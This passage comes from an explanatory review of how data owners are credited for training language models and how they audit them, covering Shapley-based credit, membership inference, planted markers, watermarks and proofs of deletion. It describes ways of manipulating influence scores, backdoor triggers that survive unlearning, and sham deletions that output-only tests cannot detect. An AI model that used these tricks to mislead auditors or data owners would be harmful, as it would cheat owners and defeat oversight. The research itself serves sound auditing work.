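Matching the formula to AdamW roughly doubled most of these scores. The remaining error came mainly from treating a curved path as a series of straight lines, and it grew with larger steps and longer training. Even a score of 0.84 measures only ranking, so it doesn't show that one note deserves twice as much money as another. The test also removed a record from only one step, whereas a hospital would want to know what its notes contributed over all of training.

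A broader test trains many models on random parts of the data. The researcher predicts each model's performance on a question by adding up the scores of the records it trained on, then checks how closely the predicted ranking of the models matches the real one. Traceprop, Nautival's tool, scored 0.64 on this test with a very small language model, about the same as the best version of LogIX, an existing tool. But Traceprop is faster. It collects compressed gradients during training instead of afterwards, which added 2.6% to the training time of a model with a billion weights, compared with 10.7% for LogIX.

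On a larger model already trained on general text, no method scored much above 0.07. Nautival's explanation is that such a model already has most of what it needs and barely depends on any single new example. If so, crediting individual notes may be nearly meaningless for a hospital that only adapts a finished model, even if its notes together matter a great deal.

Removing the data credited with an output can also have less effect than expected. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment with a small language model in which researchers removed the 10% of documents estimated to have the most influence on toxic output. Toxicity fell by at most 10%. The influence scores partly reflected common grammatical words and isolated odd words in harmless text.

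### Crediting a whole source

Owners usually want credit for a collection rather than for each record. Nautival tested crediting answers to whole sources, using tabular data about people whose columns came from different sources, such as a loan application and a credit bureau. For each source, Traceprop combines the size of the answer's gradient in that source's columns with the estimated influence of the related training records. The comparison method uses only the gradient's size. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first.

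| Dataset | Traceprop | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| Loan defaults (Home Credit) | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| Loans (Lending Club) | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| Bank marketing | 48.1% | 50.3% |

Traceprop did better on three of the four datasets. It did slightly worse on the fourth, the bank data, but that difference could be due to chance after correcting for four comparisons. Nautival notes that the bank data came from a single table that was later split into "sources", while the other three datasets had several real sources.

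This is encouraging for a lender that buys different kinds of information about the same customers. It provides little evidence about two hospitals that hold the same kind of notes about different patients, because their data isn't in separate columns. Even in the best case, the method identified the wrong source a third of the time.

### Two owners with the same fact

Better estimates would not settle how to divide the credit. Suppose hospitals A and B each hold notes showing that a drug can cause a rash. Either hospital's notes are enough to produce a correct answer about the rash, which earns $1.

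*Data Shapley* (2019) describes the simplest rule, leave-one-out:

credit = value with all the data − value without this owner's data

Suppose A's and B's data both contain the fact behind an answer worth $1, and each owner's credit is the value lost when only their data is removed. Removing A's data changes nothing, because B's data still contains the fact, so A's credit is $1 − $1 = $0. B's credit is also $0, even though removing both would lose the whole dollar. The same thing happens if a retrieval system finds the fact in two owners' documents and a tester removes one at a time.

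The Shapley value, from game theory, considers every order in which the owners could join and averages what each adds on arrival. If A joins first, A adds $1 and B adds nothing. If B joins first, the reverse happens. Each therefore gets 50 cents. The general formula is

credit of *i* = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (V(S with *i*) − V(S))

where the sum covers every group *S* of the other owners, |S| is the group's size, *n* is the number of owners, and *V* is the value a group produces. It is the only rule that pays out exactly the total value, treats owners with equal contributions equally, gives nothing to an owner who never adds anything, and adds up correctly across several questions.

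The drawback is that the number of groups doubles with each added owner. In ordinary training, each group would need its own trained model. FlexOlmo requires less computation because the host can switch experts off instead. Its seven owners form 128 groups, so a full calculation for one answer would take 128 runs, which is feasible for occasional audits. With 30 owners, it would take more than a billion runs.

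*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) uses a similar example to show how easily an owner can exploit the rule. Suppose A registers a second time with a copy of its notes. The three accounts can now be ordered in six ways, and each comes first in two of them, so each gets a third of the dollar. A collects 67 cents and B only 33, although the answer is no better than before. With ten accounts, A would collect 91 cents.

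### Contributors who inflate their share

The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, gives every group of owners equal weight. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove that when extra data brings diminishing returns, owners who register one extra copy of their data never lower their total Shapley payment and can raise it. The same copy leaves their total Banzhaf payment unchanged.

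That protects the budget better than it protects the other hospital. In the example, each hospital starts with 50 cents under the Banzhaf value. After A registers twice, each of the three accounts gets 25 cents, so A still gets 50 cents in total, but B's share falls to 25. The scheme now pays out only 75 cents. If it scales the payments up to distribute the full dollar, A gets 67 cents, the same as under the Shapley value.

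Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, group near-identical records and calculate credit for each group instead of each account. In a simulated market with eight providers, one that duplicated data across several accounts earned 1.74 times what it would have earned by acting honestly when credit was based on the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with the grouped version.

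Grouping doesn't stop a provider that splits its data among accounts without copying anything. Suppose an answer needs data from both A and B, so each earns half. If A splits its data between two accounts and both parts are essential, the answer needs all three accounts and A again collects two thirds. In the simulation, splitting data among three accounts still earned about 1.6 times the honest payment. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a shell company attack.

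Burnat and Davidson prove that no scheme can pay every registered account its exact Shapley value and also make false accounts unprofitable in all cases. When they tried treating less similar records as copies, they merged honest providers' data, and splitting data across accounts became more profitable. Hospital notes full of standard phrases could be wrongly merged in the same way. A consortium of licensed hospitals can check who is behind each account, but this would be much harder in a market open to anonymous authors.

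An owner can also raise its credit by changing what it contributes. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied federated learning with ten participants, each with images from only some categories. The participant with the least credit generated artificial images of categories it lacked, adjusted them so that its updates pointed in the same direction as the group's progress, and mixed them with its real data. Its credit ranking rose from last to between second and seventh in nine tests. A standard filter for unusual updates caught it no more often than random guessing would.

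Some of the credit may have been deserved, although Gao and colleagues present this as manipulation. The images came from a generator trained on the same kind of pictures. In one test the shared model's accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points, though in others it fell by up to 4.4. A hospital that generates useful training examples has contributed something, even if it claims payment for patient data it did not provide.

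### Hosts that reduce the payment

The host usually pays, so it has the opposite incentive. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) considers a dishonest party that trains the model and calculates the influence scores. That party can shift credit between owners by slightly changing the model's weights, without changing the data or greatly affecting the model's accuracy.

An independent auditor may not solve this. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an honest third party calculates the scores from the real data and model, and that the company never sees the scores. The company can still choose how to train the model. A passage that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a small gradient, so gradient-based methods tend to assign it little influence, however much the model learned from it. Training further on authors' books can therefore reduce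 the authors' payments. Unlearning free books can reduce those payments further by making the free books' gradients larger.

They tested this on a small language model trained on 20 classic books, treating 15 as the work of authors entitled to payment and five as free. For each word they checked, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training passages.

| Training | Accuracy at predicting the authors' text | Authors' share of $1, using TRAK | Authors' share of $1, using LoGra |
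|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Further training on the authors' books | 60.5% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | 58.0% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | 48.4% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

Keating and colleagues argue that the company keeps the value of the authors' work, because a language model judge matched the new outputs to the right book more often than before. The fall in accuracy from 68.1% to 48.4% weakens that argument, since a company might not want to sell the resulting model. Further training alone is more worrying, because it is ordinary practice and cut payments by 7–9%. LoGra resisted the stronger attack much better than TRAK, so the choice of attribution method could matter a great deal in a contract.

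*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about royalties for AI-generated music. Contracts that pay in proportion to reported scores cannot deter some kinds of manipulation of those scores, so someone other than the creator must oversee the calculation. The paper suggests the platform could do this, but the platform's interest in low payments would be a problem. An outside auditor would need authority over the training process as well as access to the scores.

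### Credit and privacy pull in opposite directions

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a model, and therefore how much credit it can be given. Suppose a model trained without a certain note would answer a question correctly half the time, averaged over many training runs. With ε = 0.1 and no allowance for the guarantee to fail, including the note can raise this to at most 55%, so the note can be credited with no more than five percentage points. At ε = 1, the maximum rises to 82%.

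A hospital with 1,000 notes can still earn credit for patterns that run across them, because the combined limit at ε = 0.1 per note is 100, which rules out almost nothing. A patient with one unusual note, or a freelance writer with one article, can't have both strong privacy and a large share of the payment.

Publishing the scores used to assign credit creates a separate privacy risk, even if the model itself leaks nothing. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that a high score can reveal that a record was in the training data and that it was unusual. If a question about a rare disease earns one small clinic most of the payment, an observer can guess that the clinic has treated a patient with that disease. Adding noise to the scores hides this, but also hides the differences between records that the scores are meant to measure.

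The same limit does reduce the gain from lying. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) notes that under differential privacy, one participant's gain from lying is at most roughly proportional to ε.

Paying each hospital a monthly total would reveal less than paying for each answer. Suppose the scheme could guarantee that one patient's note changes all the hospitals' payments by no more than $1 in total. For ε = 0.1, the standard method would then add random noise of around $10 to each payment, which hardly matters to a hospital that earns $50,000. That guarantee is difficult to make. Fu and colleagues found that the usual approximations to influence functions don't firmly limit how much one record can change the scores, so the scheme would have to cap each note's effect itself. The cap would most reduce the credit for the rare notes that contributed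 most.

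## Can an owner prove that data was used, or that it was deleted?

A publisher can claim credit only from a company that admits it trained on the publisher's articles. If the company denies it, the publisher has to gather evidence from outside by querying the model. A hospital that has withdrawn its notes wants evidence that the model no longer depends on them. Owners can gather good evidence of use from outside, particularly if they marked the data before releasing it. But a model's answers can't prove deletion, so the owner has to trust somebody or something else to confirm it.

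### What a membership score is worth

Membership inference gives a document a score, such as the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens. A high score alone is weak evidence that the model trained on the document, because a model may also assign a high score to a standard consent form it never trained on. The owner therefore needs a comparison group of similar documents that the model definitely did not train on, and sets a threshold that few of them exceed. The share that exceeds it is the false-positive rate.

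When a test is used to support an accusation, a low false-positive rate matters more than high overall accuracy. Suppose a test has a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 4.8% of the documents a model trained on. Given 1,000 used and 1,000 unused documents, it flags about 48 used ones and 10 unused ones. It classifies only 52% of the documents correctly, but a flagged document has an 83% chance of being a used one. A second test that classifies 70% of each kind correctly flags 700 used documents and 300 unused ones, so a document it flags has only a 70% chance of being a used one.

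A flag is also less reliable when the developer used few of the documents. If the developer trained on only 20 of the 2,000, the stricter test flags about one of those 20, along with 20 unused documents.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders can't establish the false-positive rate of a membership inference attack on a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model without the document, but outsiders don't know the full training data or procedure. The usual substitutes, such as comparing the document with articles published after training ended, are misleading. Those articles mention new names and events, so the model may score them lower than older articles even if it trained on neither.

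An author might instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published book and to unpublished drafts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it had learned the name from reviews and fan sites. This objection applies less to a hospital, since people don't generally discuss its patients' notes online.

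### Inserting documents into OLMo 2

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, replacing some of the text. They could do this because Ai2 has published the model's training data, data order and intermediate versions. The rerun let them compare versions of the model trained with and without the original text in that stage, a comparison that real owners lack.

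The researchers first formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict. The researchers inserted one document from each pair, chosen by a coin flip. The insertions made up 0.135% of the tokens, and the other text and its order stayed the same. Ai2's own model therefore shows how the new model would have behaved without the insertions.

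The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, and one document from each pair was inserted into the training data once. Training raised the inserted documents' log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token more than it raised their partners', making each token about 2% more likely by comparison. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure clearly affects the model.

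That trace rarely identifies a particular document, because the gains varied between pairs by more than the average effect. Measured against Ai2's model, the test had an AUC of 0.767, meaning that a randomly chosen used document would score higher than a randomly chosen unused one 76.7% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

Real owners would do worse, because they don't have such a close comparison model. Without any comparison model, the best score reached an AUC of 0.566. Comparing against the public version of OLMo 2 from before the stage raised it to 0.603, and comparing against a model trained on the same data in a different order raised it to 0.745. An outsider could produce that second model only by repeating the training on the same mixture of data.

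The test also detects some kinds of documents more often than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, it detected 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. The detection rate for short, formulaic clinical notes may be closer to the rate for the posts, but the study did not test any.

Repetition helps much more. The researchers inserted some arXiv papers several times:

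| Copies inserted | Extra log-probability per token | Papers detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs, so the threshold depends on one or two unused papers. Still, a passage that clinicians have copied into eight notes should be much easier to detect than one that appears once.

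Later training overwrites some of the evidence. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the training stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect, while those inserted near the end kept up to 82%. But training updates get smaller as the stage goes on, so late documents had a smaller effect to begin with. These two tendencies nearly cancelled out, so early documents were about as detectable at the end as late ones.

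Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions before releasing it, and an owner might fear that this removes the traces. The researchers put both models through Ai2's official procedure to find out:

| Stage | AUC | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| After example answers | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.708 | 4.8% |
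| After reinforcement learning | 0.697 | 4.7% |

About 89% of the average effect remained after the whole procedure. These tests also require the probability of every token, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

### Combining many documents

An owner usually wants to know whether a company used its collection, and a collection gives much stronger evidence than a single document. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309 / √13, or about 0.0086, so the expected difference is 2.6 standard deviations above zero. A test on those 13 pairs with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the training 80% of the time. With the older public version as the comparison model, the test would need 87 pairs to reach the same detection rate.

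Averaging removes random variation but not a bias in the comparison. ArXiv papers that the model had not trained on still gained 0.042 per token because it had trained on other arXiv papers, which is more than the 0.023 gained from inserting a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in over 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

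*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) found that such problems are common. It tested three methods on 25 models, mostly to see whether the models had trained on particular benchmarks, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. The most reliable method, dataset inference, calculates several membership scores for the suspect collection and for one the model has not seen, then tests whether they differ by more than chance. Under controlled conditions it gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, with no false accusations, but it raised false alarms when the two collections differed in kind.

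The second method trains a model to write the comparison text, so the owner needs no unseen documents. It was right in 12 of the same 32 cases, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a model to imitate the owner's documents convincingly. The third, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model being tested another document from the collection makes its predictions less confident, which suggests that it was trained on the collection. CoDeC flagged every collection, used or unused, so it was right half the time.

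An owner may also want to identify which documents a company used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) combines passage scores into a score for each document, then uses those scores to test the collection and flag suspicious documents. The framework corrects for the number of documents tested, since checking 1,000 unused documents at a 1% false-positive rate would otherwise flag about ten. Its case studies include medical questions and answers.

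A hospital can prepare a fair comparison group before it contributes any data. For example, it could randomly choose a tenth of its patients and hold back all their notes, which would have the same style, subjects and dates as the rest. Because each patient's notes stay together, text copied from one of a patient's notes to another can't end up in both groups. The hospital would contribute slightly less data, and nobody could later use the held-back notes for training.

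### Planting a random marker

An owner can avoid the need for comparison documents by adding something random to the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that has never trained on an article has no reason to prefer its number over any other. If the publisher ranks all the possible numbers by how likely the model finds them, then

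false-positive rate ≤ k / number of possible markers

where the publisher claims a match only if the true number is among the top *k*. The publisher can also test a sample. If it compares the true number with 999 random ones and the true number comes in the top ten, the chance of that happening without training is at most 1%. This calculation requires no knowledge of the company's data or training, because the publisher made the random choice itself.

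The guarantee limits false accusations, but the test may still miss real use. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted artificial passages in public-domain books to see whether they could detect a model's training on them. A team they worked with then trained a 1.3-billion-weight model on three trillion tokens that included the books. The researchers could not detect short and medium-length passages repeated 100 times in a book, but they could detect 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.748. That much repetition adds 100,000 tokens to a book, which roughly doubles the length of the average book in the study.

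A publisher could hide that much text in a web page's code, but developers often remove duplicated passages before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested slightly different copies, with four of every 100 tokens replaced. This lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87 and made the markers much less likely to be deleted as duplicates.

Some data already contains random strings that can serve as markers, such as shortened web addresses and the fingerprints that software assigns to files. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) show how an auditor can generate new strings in the same format and check whether the model gives the real ones higher probability. In tests on open models with known training data, the method identified collections that had been used in training, with no false positives.

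Random strings already in the data, such as shortened web addresses, can serve as evidence even if the owner released the data years ago. They are also harder to filter out than planted nonsense because they occur everywhere. But the same shortened address may appear on several websites, so a match shows only that the model trained on some page containing it. Strings that exist nowhere else, such as a hospital's randomly generated document numbers, would be better evidence if nobody removes them before training.

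### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark spreads the marker through ordinary wording. In Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, a language model rewrites exam questions under the control of a secret key. At each position, the key and the preceding two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the rewriting favours green words. A model that later trains on the questions picks up a slight preference for the same words. If 550 of its 1,000 predictions are green, when chance would give about 500, the p-value is below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on the watermarked text.)

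The team trained models with one billion weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens, with the watermarked questions mixed in. Once the questions had raised a model's accuracy on one exam by 5%, the test for the watermark gave a p-value of about 0.001. The test needs the model's predictions at every position in the watermarked text. A company could run it without sharing its weights, but the data owner would then have to trust the company's result.

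Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, need only a model's generated text to test whether it was trained on a dataset. Before training, they randomly choose 250 pairs of common words, such as "below" and "prevent", and lightly edit the data so that the words in each pair appear together more often. After training, they ask the model for thousands of new texts and check whether the paired words appear together unusually often.

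Suppose there are 1,000 possible pairs, the owner's key contains 50 of them, and 100 of the 1,000 are unusually common in the model's text. If the model never trained on the data, about five of those 100 should be in the key. The probability of finding 15 would be below one in 10,000. As with the nine-digit numbers, the calculation depends only on the owner's random choice.

The method detected training in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 36 and 10 for two earlier methods that also use only generated text. It still worked on all four models when watermarked text made up 3.3% of the training tokens, but only on the two larger ones at 0.7%. The experiments covered brief extra training on a finished model, so the results apply better to a company adapting a model to a hospital's notes than to one training a model from scratch on trillions of tokens.

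A hospital might also worry that the editing changes what its data means, since an AI judge found that 4% to 7% of the edited questions no longer meant quite the same thing. The hospital could leave its own records untouched and edit only the copy it contributes, but a model for doctors would then learn from the altered notes. Huang and colleagues add that no watermark can survive every rewriting, so a company that paraphrases its training data may remove the watermark.

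Further training on other text is a less effective way to remove a watermark. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a second round of training on human writing weakened the trace but did not erase it. Watermarks can also pass from one model to another. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for detecting the watermark in models trained on a watermarked model's answers. A hospital that watermarked its expert's answers might therefore detect that someone had secretly trained a student model on them.

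### Why answers cannot prove deletion

The same tests can show that a deletion failed. If a model still assigns unusually high probability to a hospital's planted numbers after the host claims to have removed the notes, the notes still have some influence on it. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, built stronger tests by training many models to learn how they respond to each passage after it is deleted. They tested passages that were especially likely to leave traces. For one approximate deletion method, the tests distinguished up to 54% of the deleted sequences from text the model had never seen, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

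Passing a test that checks only a model's answers doesn't prove that a deletion succeeded. To prove this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues start with any model that passes and add to one of its hidden layers the internal features of the model from before the deletion. They give every connection from those features to the output a weight of zero. The resulting model answers every possible question the same way as the one they started with, so no such test can distinguish them, but it still holds everything the model had learned before the deletion.

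Real deletion methods can hide information in a similar way. The researchers trained image classifiers on pictures, some containing a hidden trigger that made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label. Editing one layer, the last or a middle one, cut the trigger's success rate from 77–100% to 1.5–7.8%, depending on the trigger. After an edit to the last layer, a single training step on 128 images, eight of them containing the trigger, brought the rate back to at least 76%. The same step left a classifier that had never learned the trigger at 1–2%, so the edited classifier must still have contained it.

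One recommended way to check that data was deleted is to compare every layer of the model with models retrained without the data. An outside data owner can't do that, because it requires access to the model's weights and the money to retrain.

### Building evidence into the deletion

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider should produce the evidence. It compares the model before and after deletion by calculating

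gap = average over tokens of (log P(old model) − log P(new model))

The gap should be large for deleted text and close to zero for everything else. Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap for deleted text, so the researchers train the new model until that gap reaches about 6, which makes each deleted token on average about 400 times less likely than before. On the TOFU benchmark, the gap then separated deleted from retained answers almost perfectly for every method they tested.

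However, Tiwary and colleagues point out that a gap large enough to prove deletion can also reveal that the data was once in the model. A model that finds one patient's details strangely unlikely gives away that somebody removed them. For one unlearning method, widening the gap raised an attacker's AUC from about 0.60 to 0.80, even without access to the old model. (An attacker who does have both models can use the before-and-after comparisons.)

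The proposed solution to this problem undermines the proof. The original model drafts each answer, and the system calculates the gap for the draft. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the words that caused it. This reduced the attacker's AUC to between 0.61 and 0.65 across all the methods. But the original model, which was trained on the patient's notes, still writes every answer, so the notes' influence is filtered from the answers rather than deleted from the model. The audit therefore shows only that the provider has a second model that treats the notes differently.

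The owner must also trust the provider to calculate the gap honestly, because only the provider has both models. A large gap isn't evidence that the new model resembles one that never trained on the data. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a single exposure changed the log-probability by about 0.02 per token. The TOFU models had memorised their data much more thoroughly, but a forced gap of 6 is still a sign of active suppression.

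### Records, cryptographic proofs and hardware

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that forgetting can be proved from the way a model is computed, but not from its outputs. An owner would then need evidence about the computation, and several kinds are possible.

A developer can keep a training log that lists every document and the order in which they were used. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the log before training starts, any later change to the log can be detected. The log alone doesn't show that the developer left nothing out, but an auditor can rerun the training from it and check whether the weights match, apart from small differences between machines. OLMo 2's published records were complete enough for outsiders to repeat a whole stage of its training.

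A full rerun takes as much computation as the original training, so the auditor might rerun a random sample of steps from saved versions of the model. If the developer had falsified 5% of the steps, checking 60 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The audit would probably miss a single step that secretly used a hospital's notes. The auditor also has to see everyone's data, which hospitals may not accept.

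A cryptographic proof of training could avoid that disclosure. The developer would publish fingerprints of the dataset and the weights, together with a proof that an agreed program had produced the weights from the dataset. Anyone could check the proof without seeing either. The hospital would also need a proof that its notes were absent from the dataset, but comparing fingerprints would miss a reworded note because its fingerprint would be different. The main obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it, and training a language model is already an enormous computation.

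With attested deletion, the model stays inside an enclave, which runs an agreed deletion program and signs a report that it did so. This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the hospital has to trust the hardware. The report proves only that the program ran, so if the program uses approximate unlearning, traces of the notes may remain.

| Evidence | What it can show | Whom or what the owner must trust |
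|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | That traces of the data remain | The host, to give the owner the same model as everyone else |
| Auditable unlearning | That two models treat the data differently | The provider, which holds both models and calculates the gap |
| Training log with reruns | That the listed data produced the weights | An auditor who can see all the data |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The same, without revealing the data | The cryptography, and the host to use the model it proved |
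| Attested deletion | That an enclave ran the agreed program | The chipmaker, the hardware's operator and whoever reviewed the program |

If a copy made before the deletion later becomes part of another model, the hospital may find out only by testing that model for the hospital's markers. It should therefore keep the secret key and the held-back notes after it withdraws.
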